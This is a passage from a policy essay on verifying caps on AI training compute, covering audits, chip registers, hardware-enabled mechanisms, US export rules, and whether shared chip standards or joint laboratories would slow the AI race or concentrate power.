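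Dean and Larsen would first put the reports in the safety framework that California's law SB 53 requires of large developers, then move them to a place where a false statement carries serious liability, such as a company's financial filings. Executives and directors who might have to answer for the figures would have good reason to investigate their own company. *Risk Disclosure Lessons For AI Cos. From Dot-Com Era* (Connor, Huffman and Zhou, 2026) reports that after the dot-com boom, regulators and courts became less interested in whether telecommunications companies had technically followed accounting rules and more interested in whether their disclosures gave a faithful picture of the business. A similar standard would help with compute reports, because a company could follow every classification rule and still give a misleading total. But securities law mainly protects investors, who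 may not mind much if a company exceeds a cap and gets a better model, so a cap would need its own penalties.

A penalty deters a company that cares only about profit if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

A Formula One team caught exceeding its testing limit loses ten tests for every extra one it ran. If losing a test hurts a team as much as an extra test helps it, the team benefits from cheating only if the chance of detection is below 10%. The same penalty could work for compute if it came much sooner than Red Bull's penalty for overspending did, and reports every two weeks would help speed it up.

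Employees may notice things that auditors miss. The AI Futures Project suggests that if the penalties are harsh enough, interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute. Congress is considering a whistleblower law for chip exports. The Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act in May 2026, and whistleblowers could receive 10% to 30% of the resulting fines under it, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The Commerce Department would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and employers could not dismiss or harass the person who made it.

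### Finding every chip

An auditor can't tell from a company's own log whether the log leaves out any compute. The auditor needs a separate count of the chips, which a register could provide by recording where each chip was and who was using it. Suppose the register shows that a developer had the equivalent of 500,000 H100s for two weeks. The developer's log should account for 168 million H100-hours, including idle time. If the entries add up to only 160 million, the auditor can ask about the other 8 million.

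The register would have to list users as well as owners. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Renting makes the auditor's job easier in one respect, because the cloud company keeps its own records of what it rents out and bills for every hour. Google's and Meta's AI divisions use chips that their parent companies own, so there may be no outside bill to compare with the log.

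Governments could also require large clusters to be in monitored data centres, as MIRI's draft treaty does for anything above 16 H100s. Big clusters are hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity. If each chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, while 16 need only about 22 kilowatts. Infrared images can also reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. But Ansari notes that power use alone isn't enough to distinguish AI training from other work, such as a climate simulation, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

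*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes attaching taps to the network inside a monitored data centre and sending the evidence to a secure auditing environment. That environment would give inspectors only the facts both sides had agreed to disclose, so the developer could keep its other secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a method with the similar aim of showing that a cluster ran no undeclared jobs. The method does not show whether the declared jobs were allowed, so somebody would still have to classify them.

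It may be easier to check that a cluster only runs approved models than to check that its training stays within a limit. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying too heavily on the easier check, which suits a complete pause in training. A 15% cap allows some training, so it needs the harder check.

Assessments of how soon any of this could work differ partly because they concern different tasks. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that can be verified now or in the near future. The blogger David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, says that the technical tools for an international treaty aren't ready. He thinks a pause on training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Both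 could be right, because auditors can already examine the books of a cooperative American company, but countries that expect each other to cheat need much stronger evidence. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that in such cases even an accurate breakdown of compute between training and inference would reveal too little, because it wouldn't show which models a country is training or using.

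### Chips that report on themselves

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into a chip that reports on or limits the chip's use. Ansari assessed 20 functions for monitoring, verification and enforcement, including some that need no change to the chip, and rated them from ready to speculative.

| Function | Readiness according to Ansari |
|---|---|
| Examining cloud companies' usage and billing records | Ready now |
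| Detecting large clusters from their power use | Ready now as a rough check; identifying AI work needs more engineering |
| Recognising training runs from power and network data | Ready now if the operator cooperates; otherwise needs more engineering |
| Checking the identity of cloud customers | Needs more engineering |
| Counting operations securely inside the chip | Needs research and development |
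| Cryptographic proof of what a training run did | Among the least mature |
| Limits that the chip itself enforces | Among the least mature |

Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, memory use and power. But Nvidia designed them to find faults, so they offer weak protection against an owner who wants to mislead an inspector. They might be good enough for a domestic rule if companies cooperate.

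A more secure design would work like a prepaid electricity meter. Thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip would each hold an allowance that falls as the chip works, and the chip would need a new licence to continue when the allowance ran out. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. In another design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, a separate processor checks everything that enters or leaves the AI chip, and a tamper-proof case protects it. One case is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but the whole design depends on that processor, and nobody has published a good estimate of how much it would slow the chip.

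Neither design has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have the new functions, a total of five and a half to eight years. If work had begun in April 2026, when he published his paper, the system would be ready between late 2031 and 2034. Dean and Larsen want their cap to begin in January 2027, so it would have to depend on records, auditors and inspections for its first several years. Ansari also warns that chip manufacturing may have spread to more companies and countries by the time the system is ready, which would make it harder to get these functions into every chip.

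In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss how rival countries might come to trust such a device. The countries could adapt an existing open design or develop a new one together, and justify each choice to one another. If they couldn't cooperate that closely, each side could make its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors gave different results. An international body would oversee production and keep a register of chip factories, data centres and any AI chips without the device.

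It would also examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If somebody had compromised 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. With 100 compromised devices, the chance would be about 10%. Sampling at this rate therefore protects much better against a large secret training cluster than against misuse of a few chips. Ansari thinks a device doesn't have to be impossible to defeat as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is roughly the standard nuclear inspectors use.

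### Chip security in Congress

The United States may soon require exported AI chips to have a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The act would give the Commerce Department a year to impose this requirement. Chip makers would also have to share credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

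The committee's version of the bill lets the Commerce Department choose how to verify a chip's location, though some reports describe the bill as mandating location tracking. A chip could signal its location, inspectors could visit the data centre, or the company could attest to where the chip is. The bill doesn't require a way to switch chips off remotely, and Commerce could waive parts of the rules if they harmed American competitiveness. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects to the provision for "periodic" inspections and argues that they should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. She has no legal training, but her objection is sensible.

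The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when reporters asked it to confirm his account. Soon afterwards, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where chips are for government audits.

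In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. They also agreed to add the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Congress had not yet passed the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

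The Commerce Department's November rule on rented compute already covers users as well as locations. ChinaTalk reports that data centres abroad must answer questions about their customers, and that Commerce treats any that don't answer as potentially in violation. Existing providers had 90 days to get any licence they needed. Neither this rule nor the Chip Security Act would show how an American developer divides its chips between research and customers. At most, they would help build a register and give chip makers practice in tracking their products.

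### Would uniform chips make checking easier?

Dean and Larsen's sample log lists four types of chip from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. If an auditor needs one conversion ratio for training and another for inference, converting four types to a common unit requires six ratios, all of which the companies may dispute. If every developer used the same chip, the auditor could count hours instead. Inspectors would need to learn only one device, and a register would cover fewer kinds of product. Checking a job by rerunning part of it would also be easier, because different chips round numbers and order their calculations differently. These advantages would weaken whenever a new generation of chips arrived, since developers would use the old and new ones side by side for years.

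Governments could get some of these benefits by standardising only the security processor and letting companies compete on everything else, including the AI chip itself. Formula One teams similarly use the same electronic control unit in cars with different engines. Aarne and Petrie note that manufacturers often integrate security functions closely with the rest of their chips, which makes those functions difficult for others to copy. A separate standard device would avoid this problem, but it would give considerable power to whoever controlled it.

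A flaw in a standard security device could undermine the checks on every developer at once, just as the stiff rear structure affected every NASCAR team. Using two processors from different makers would reduce this risk, but it would cost more and give inspectors two designs to examine. Uniform chips wouldn't help inspectors classify how compute is used, since the same chip can run a safety experiment and then train a more capable model.

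## How standardised is AI hardware already, and who supplies it?

AI developers already share much of their hardware, although no rule requires them to. Google's and Nvidia's chips compete, but TSMC in Taiwan makes both, using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Unlike the single suppliers that racing series appointed deliberately, AI suppliers mostly became dominant because hardly anyone else could make the product or because customers had built so much around it.

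The standards differ from layer to layer. Some are open, so any company can build to them. Others belong to a single company, which decides who may use them. A few are conventions that people follow because everyone else does.

### The machines and the factories

A chip factory prints circuits on silicon with light, and the finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). Its design is proprietary, and there is no common standard that a rival could build to. ASML sold 17 EUV machines for €4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

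ASML (2026) expects its planned output for 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand, and some customers already want to place orders for 2030. Anyone hoping to open a rival factory for advanced chips would have to join the queue for ASML's machines.

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC leads the companies that use these machines. It earned a record 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

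Those shares include chips for phones and many other products. TSMC's share of AI chips is probably higher, since it makes Nvidia's chips as well as the custom chips of Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (surveyed in Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)*, 2026). A developer that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's therefore still depends on TSMC.

Moving a chip design to another manufacturer is hard because each manufacturer has its own rules for laying out a circuit, so engineers have to redo much of the design. Large chip buyers used to insist on a second source, an additional manufacturer licensed to make the same part. Intel licensed AMD to make the processor in IBM's personal computer because IBM wanted a second source. Nvidia's and Google's best AI chips don't have one.

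### Memory with an open standard

To shorten the time that AI chips spend waiting for data, their makers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips, right beside the processor. An industry body called JEDEC publishes the standard. In the newest version, HBM4, each stack has 2,048 data connections that carry 8 gigabits a second each. There are eight bits in a byte, so

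stack bandwidth = 2,048 × 8 ÷ 8 = 2,048 gigabytes a second

Suppliers compete to exceed the JEDEC standard. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix has won two-thirds of Nvidia's next-gen high-bandwidth memory orders* (2026) reports that Samsung's HBM4 reaches 11 gigabits a second per connection, which would give about 2,800 gigabytes a second. Samsung also had to pass Nvidia's and AMD's own quality tests, so meeting the standard is not enough to win an order.

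Three companies make nearly all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to figures reported by 박 (2026) in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*. (The shares total 101%, presumably because of rounding.) A year earlier, SK hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%.

Samsung gained 12 percentage points of market share in one quarter, while it was increasing its HBM4 shipments. The common standard probably helped, because a chip designer can use memory from any of the three suppliers without starting its design again. But the standard hasn't brought in many new suppliers. In the third quarter, the same three companies took 88% of revenue from DRAM, the broader type of memory that includes HBM, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

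A large customer can also buy up the supply of memory, so a rival that designs its chip for the same memory may struggle to buy any. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of multiyear memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

### AI chips from Nvidia and from its customers

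Nvidia supplied 62.5% of the AI computing power shipped from April to June 2026 and Google 25.4%, according to Epoch AI estimates in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives a fuller breakdown for the last quarter of 2025, in the equivalent number of H100s:

| Designer | H100 equivalents shipped | Share of these five |
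|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

Google seems to be gaining on Nvidia, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so a change of three or four points is weak evidence. Epoch AI also compares chips by their theoretical peak speed, as Formula One used to do.

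Nvidia's lead is larger when measured by revenue. Its data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. AMD's took in $6.7 billion in the quarter it reported last summer, according to Mint's *Nvidia's trillion-dollar chip market has friends and foes closing in*. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so only about $25 of every $100 a customer pays covers the cost of the goods. This gives its largest customers a strong reason to design their own chips.

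Google has designed its own AI chips, called TPUs, for more than a decade, and Amazon has a line called Trainium. Amazon's chief executive said in July that the company's whole chip business, which also makes ordinary processors, would have annual revenue of more than $25 billion if it were a separate company. But most of these companies also need outside help. Broadcom, which works on Google's TPUs, and Marvell, which works on Amazon's Trainium, have about 95% of the business of helping other companies design custom AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

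Google and Amazon also sell computing power to companies that compete with them. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and Claude competes with Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova models. If TPUs were scarce, Google would have to decide how to split them between Gemini and a rival. The FIA requires McLaren's former electronics company to treat all Formula One teams equally, but Google has no general duty to treat its customers that way. Anthropic is now planning its own chips, according to Mint.

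Nvidia is in a similar position on a smaller scale, since it publishes its own Nemotron models and has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic.

Control over chips also depends on who owns them after the sale. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most because of its TPUs.

### Connecting the chips

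When thousands of chips train one model, they have to exchange results constantly. Suppose each training step takes 80 milliseconds of calculation and then 20 milliseconds of exchange. If the links between chips were half as fast, the exchange would take 40 milliseconds, and the chips would sit idle for a third of the time instead of a fifth.

NVLink, which connects the chips in a rack, is Nvidia's proprietary technology. Nvidia began licensing it in 2025 under the name NVLink Fusion. A customer could combine its own processor with Nvidia's AI chips, or its own AI chips with Nvidia's processor, but couldn't leave Nvidia out altogether. Amazon, which competes with Nvidia, has said its Trainium4 chip will support NVLink Fusion.

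Other companies have written open alternatives:

| Interface | What it covers | Who controls it | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink and NVLink Fusion | Links between chips in a rack | Nvidia | On sale in Nvidia's racks |
| UALink | Links between up to 1,024 chips | A consortium that includes AMD, Amazon, Google, Intel, Meta and Microsoft | First full specification in April 2025 |
| Ultra Ethernet | Links between racks | A consortium within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation | First full specification in June 2025; compatible products on sale |
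| Open Compute Project | Designs for racks, power, cooling and servers | A non-profit foundation that Facebook helped start in 2011 | In wide use |

Ultra Ethernet had an easier start than UALink because it builds on Ethernet, which data centres already used. AMD sells a network card designed for it. Broadcom's latest Ethernet switch chip, Tomahawk 6, went into volume production in March 2026, while Nvidia's competing product was not due in volume until the second half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware.

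UALink needs new switches. To avoid waiting for them, AMD planned to send UALink traffic over Ethernet equipment in its Helios rack, which it planned to sell in the second half of 2026. Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, meanwhile, brought in nearly $20 billion in their first quarter of production shipments.

Nvidia belongs to the Ultra Ethernet group and has given one of its rack designs to the Open Compute Project, so it doesn't oppose open standards in general. But it has kept control of the link closest to the chip, where a common standard would make it easiest for customers to switch to another company's chips.

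Nvidia's rivals disagree about what should replace NVLink. Broadcom was an early supporter of UALink but later promoted its own version of Ethernet for the same job. In October 2025 the Open Compute Project started another Ethernet effort, whose members include AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia. A chip designer that wants to avoid NVLink therefore has to guess which alternative will last.

### CUDA and the cost of switching

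Most researchers write their training code in a framework, usually PyTorch, which Meta created, or JAX, which Google created. Both are free and open source. PyTorch has belonged to a foundation since 2022, but it is a standard only through common use.

The framework passes each operation to a kernel, a small program that runs on the chip. A fast kernel has to suit the chip's memory and timing closely. CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007, is its system for writing and running kernels, and it includes a large library of finished ones. CUDA is free to use, but it works only with Nvidia's chips, and its licence restricts translating its output to run on other companies' chips.

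A PyTorch program that runs well on an Nvidia chip may run slowly on an AMD chip, or fail at an operation for which nobody has written a good kernel. Programmers usually write kernels for Nvidia's chips first because most people use them. This gives the next buyer another reason to choose Nvidia, so buyers become locked in even without a contract.

Lock-in matters less to larger buyers. Suppose a rival's chips do the same work for 20% less, and switching to them takes 50 engineers a year and costs $25 million in total. A developer that spends $10 billion a year on chips would save $2 billion a year and recover the switching cost in less than five days. A start-up that spends $20 million a year would save $4 million a year and need more than six years to recover it, and the chips would be obsolete by then. In practice, a frontier developer would need more engineers and might have to delay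 its next model, but the savings could still justify the switch.

Anthropic's use of TPUs and Trainium shows that a frontier developer can do much of its work without CUDA. Google never needed CUDA for its TPUs because it wrote a compiler, XLA, that turns JAX code into TPU instructions. But a kernel written for a TPU won't run on Trainium, so a developer that moves away from CUDA may become dependent on another company's system or, like Anthropic, pay engineers to support several.

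Portable software makes it easier to switch between chips. OpenAI's Triton language lets a programmer write a kernel once and compile it for either Nvidia's or AMD's chips, and AMD has tools that convert CUDA code. Google has also worked with Meta to make PyTorch run better on TPUs. Converted code often still needs manual tuning to run fast, so portability helps most with ordinary operations and least with the newest research.

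### Chips designed to fit the export rules

The United States has in effect imposed a restricted design on the AI chips that companies may sell to China. Under the rules of October 2022, a chip needed an export licence if it exceeded two limits at once. One was a link speed of 600 gigabytes a second, and the other was a performance score of 4,800, where

score = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

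An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 15,824. But a chip had to exceed both limits, so Nvidia made the H800 by keeping the H100's calculating speed and slowing down its links.

| Nvidia chip | Performance score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Memory speed (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 3,350 |
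| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | 4,800 |

In the earlier example, links this much slower would lengthen the exchange from 20 milliseconds to 45, so each step would take 125 milliseconds instead of 100. Software can hide some of the delay. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s and arranged the work so that the chips exchanged data while calculating.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the condition about links. It kept the main limit at 4,800 and added restrictions on most chips that scored 2,400 or more. It also limited the score per square millimetre of chip, to stop companies from avoiding the rule by selling several small, powerful chips instead of a large one. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368.

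The H20 has 15% of the H100's score, but its memory is faster. When a model writes an answer for one user, the chip must read the model's parameters from memory for each new token. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, each read takes about 21 milliseconds on an H100 and 17.5 on an H20. The restricted H20 was therefore poor at training models but better than the H100 at some of the work of running them.

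In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 too, and for other chips with similar memory or link speeds. Within months the government agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said he would also allow the H200, with 25% going to the government.

A January 2026 rule then let officials consider licences case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H100 and H200 both fit within those limits, so companies could apply to sell the H100, which the 2022 rule had kept out. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips exceed the limits.

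These changes have brought Nvidia little dependable business. China's government has discouraged companies from buying its chips, and Nvidia's forecast in November 2026 assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). The rules may also tighten again if Congress passes the export measures in the defence bill.

Nvidia adapted to the limits much as Formula One teams adapted to theirs, by keeping whatever the rules did not restrict. Regulators took a year to respond to the first change and about a year and a half to respond to the second, and Chinese developers could stockpile chips in the meantime. The rules still had some effect, because the H20 was a much weaker chip for training and Chinese buyers could not legally buy the best chips.

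### Antitrust inquiries and Hugging Face

Kirkwood (2025) reports in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* that competition authorities in the United States, Britain, the European Union, France, South Korea and China have inquired into Nvidia's business. French officials raised concerns about the industry's dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software and about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies that buy its chips. China's regulator said in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken the country's antitrust law after buying the networking company Mellanox, but it said so during a trade dispute with the United States, which weakens the finding as evidence against Nvidia.

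The American inquiry began under President Biden. Two people familiar with it said it was continuing, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, although The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) had suggested earlier, in September 2026, that it had made no progress. The two people said officials had asked whether Nvidia unfairly offered more AI chips to customers that also bought its networking equipment and processors from Groq, a start-up whose technology Nvidia had licensed.

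A supplier could apply this kind of pressure without refusing to sell anything. Suppose a cloud company could save $50 million by buying another maker's switches, but would get 10,000 more AI chips if it bought Nvidia's. If it earned $10,000 from each extra chip, it would gain $100 million and choose Nvidia's switches even if they were no better. Kirkwood reports that Nvidia has acknowledged giving priority to customers it expects to put chips to use quickly. This is a reasonable way to allocate scarce goods, but it also gives Nvidia considerable discretion.

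The Justice Department has also examined Nvidia's purchases of two software companies. Run:ai makes software that helps customers use their AI chips more efficiently, and SchedMD maintains the open-source program that assigns jobs on many supercomputers. Nvidia has promised to keep SchedMD's software open. The inquiry does not show that Nvidia did anything wrong, and it may end without a lawsuit.

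Most recently, officials have asked whether buying Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, data and tools, would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. Nvidia agreed in September to buy it for $12.93 billion and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The site has more than three million models and 18 million users, according to The Indian Express.

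Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would continue to support other companies' chips and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's. Critics replied that Nvidia could keep both promises and still make models on the site run fastest on its own hardware. Many users would probably accept the fastest option without comparing chips. Rival chip makers, which use the site to test and improve their products, may also hesitate to share their plans with a company that Nvidia owns. Huang resigned on 12 November, so his successor will decide how generously to interpret his promises.

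## Would a shared standard slow the race or concentrate power?

Nvidia's chips and software became common because developers chose them, and a developer with enough engineers can still stop using them. If a government required a shared standard, developers would lose some or all of that choice, depending on what they had to share.

An open interface standard such as UALink specifies only how parts connect, so any company may build a compatible chip. A mandated common chip or training stack requires every frontier developer to train on the same hardware or software. With a shared facility, developers would train frontier models in one place under joint control instead of separately.

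None of the main pacing proposals of 2026 would make everyone train on the same chip, so arguments about a shared chip have to draw on other industries. Shared facilities, however, already appear in draft treaties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several of these. Tolga Bilge's treaty would let only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory train models above 10^23 FLOP, and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would reserve training above 10^24 FLOP for a Multinational AGI Consortium. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can.) Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would base the threshold on risk instead of compute.

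Under either compute limit, only the joint laboratory could train another model with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues themselves recommend would leave training with the developers, and a network of government safety institutes would audit the training and could order a pause.

### What sharing saves

Whether a shared facility would slow the race depends on its budget. Suppose five developers each spend $10 billion training broadly similar models. In a shared facility, they could train one model for $10 billion and save $40 billion, or spend the full $50 billion on one model with five times the compute.

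The American chip industry tried something similar in 1987, when fourteen companies and the federal government set up SEMATECH, which ran a shared research factory in Texas. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow later estimated that it reduced its members' research spending by about $300 million a year, probably because they stopped repeating each other's work. This is good evidence that sharing can cut duplicated spending. But SEMATECH's purpose was to help American companies catch up with Japanese ones, so it isn't evidence that sharing slows a race.

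A shared AI facility could slow the race if the law also fixed its budget and banned frontier training elsewhere. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a two-player race model from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, with four inputs: the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. The larger the winner's advantage, the fewer the conditions under which both players would rationally agree to slow down. A shared facility would also reduce that advantage if every member received the finished AI system, since no member would then gain much of an advantage by hurrying. A common chip wouldn't have this effect, because whoever trained the best system on it would still keep that system.

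The best case for a common chip is that auditors could count its hours of use more easily, and each developer would know that no rival had secretly built a better one. A government could also freeze the design. AI chip performance per dollar has been rising by about 49% a year, so after a three-year freeze developers would get about 30% of the performance per dollar they would otherwise have had. They could still buy more chips unless a separate cap stopped them.

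Common hardware would probably also narrow the gaps between rivals, but it isn't clear that this would slow them down. A developer has less reason to rush if its rivals can't suddenly overtake it. But one that had given up because it was too far behind may start trying again, just as the weaker lobbyist spent more when a cap gave it an even chance.

The argument that a shared standard would slow the race is weakest for an open interface standard. Such a standard would save chip makers from designing several incompatible sets of links and switches, but nothing would stop them or their customers from spending the savings on more chips.

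### Cheaper computing, more computing

How developers respond to a lower price depends on what economists call the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. For larger price changes,

compute bought after the change = compute bought before × (old price ÷ new price)^elasticity

If a standard halves the price of compute, the results are:

| Elasticity | Compute bought | Total spending |
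|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | 0.7 times as much |
| 1 | 2 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as much | 1.4 times as much |

Developers buy more compute in every row, but they spend less only if the elasticity is below 1. A standard can therefore both save money and speed up the race.

AI probably belongs near the bottom of the table. In ChinaTalk's early 2025 interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei said that the cost of a given quality of model was falling about fourfold a year. Developers still kept spending more on training because better models were worth so much to them. Investors' enthusiasm was also growing, so lower costs don't explain all the extra spending.

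The IBM-compatible personal computer shows the same pattern over a longer period. IBM introduced its PC in August 1981 and, to save time, built it from other companies' parts, including an Intel processor and a Microsoft operating system. It published a technical manual so that others could make software and add-on cards. The main thing it kept for itself was the BIOS, the copyrighted software that starts the machine. Compaq's engineers wrote their own version without copying IBM's. In 1982 Compaq announced a computer that could run the same programs, and many other manufacturers followed.

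The cheapest IBM PC cost $1,565 in 1981, without a monitor or disk drive, and its processor ran at 4.77 megahertz. In 1997 Compaq sold a home computer for $999, also without a monitor, with a hard disk and a 133-megahertz processor. Worldwide PC sales rose from about 24 million in 1990 to more than 130 million in 2000. Over the same decade, according to Intel's annual reports, its yearly research spending rose from about $0.5 billion to $3.9 billion and its capital spending from about $0.7 billion to $6.7 billion.

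Processors would have become cheaper even without the PC standard, because manufacturers kept fitting more transistors onto each chip. The standard itself let new companies enter the market and sell to customers who already had the software. No one can observe how the industry would have developed without the standard, but nothing in this history suggests that cheaper, interchangeable parts made the industry invest less.

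Common software also spreads improvements quickly. In 2022 researchers published FlashAttention, a faster way of doing one of the main calculations in a language model. The PyTorch framework included it in March 2023, and developers who used PyTorch could then get the faster method by updating. If the law required everyone to use one training stack, every such improvement would reach every frontier developer at once.

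Cheaper entry doesn't necessarily spread power evenly. Fogelson and colleagues note that cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download, have often matched expensive proprietary ones in less than a year. But they expect capability to remain concentrated in some fields.

### Who controls the part that everyone needs?

IBM's open design spread power among computer makers, but IBM lost control of the PC to the suppliers of its closed parts. By the 1990s hundreds of companies could assemble a PC, and nearly all of them needed Microsoft's operating system and a processor that worked like Intel's. Computer makers competed on price while Intel and Microsoft earned high profits. In AI, an open standard for links between chips could similarly help chip designers and leave TSMC and ASML at least as powerful as before.

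A supplier like this can also favour some customers over others. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission accused Intel of withholding technical information from three customers, including Compaq, to pressure them in patent disputes. Computer makers needed that information early to design machines for Intel's next processor. Intel settled the case the following year.

If the law required one company's AI chip, that company could raise its price with little fear of losing customers. At a gross margin of 75%, a chip that costs $10,000 to supply sells for $40,000. Raising the margin to 80% raises the price to $50,000, a 25% increase. The higher price would slow the race a little, as a tax would, but the supplier would collect the money and would probably spend some of it on designing faster chips.

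Whoever controls the supplier would share this power. The American government already decides which Nvidia chips Chinese companies can buy. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* reports that when the government let some H200s through, an American official called the quantity trivial. The government's new rule on rented compute also led Nvidia to suspend shipments to Southeast Asia, according to Diario TI. If an international agreement required everyone to use an American chip, the United States could restrict any member's supply as it now restricts China's.

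China would be unlikely to sign such an agreement. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's pacing plan as an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies", even though the plan does not mandate any chip. The newspaper speaks for an interested party, as would any American official who called the arrangement fair.

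A shared facility would concentrate power even more. The managers of the only frontier laboratory would decide what to train, who could use it and for what, whereas customers who dislike a chip supplier can lobby for a new one. Thieves would also need to break into only one place. After the Second World War, the United States proposed putting dangerous atomic work under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. Leading AI developers would have a similar reason to delay handing over their models, and their rivals would have reason to be suspicious.

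### Flaws that everyone shares

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw that let a program read off-limits parts of a computer's memory. It affected most of the processors Intel had sold since the mid-1990s. AMD's processors ran the same programs but worked differently inside, and Meltdown did not affect them. A related flaw called Spectre affected both companies' chips. An interface standard allows different designs, which protects against some shared flaws, but mandating a single chip removes that protection.

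Some flaws may be deliberate. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards. They also warn that commercial chip makers rush new products to market and that buyers can't easily judge how secure those products are, so an existing commercial design could be a poor basis for an international standard.

A common training stack could also give every developer's models the same bad tendencies. Fogelson and colleagues suggest measuring misbehaviour by expected harm instead of frequency:

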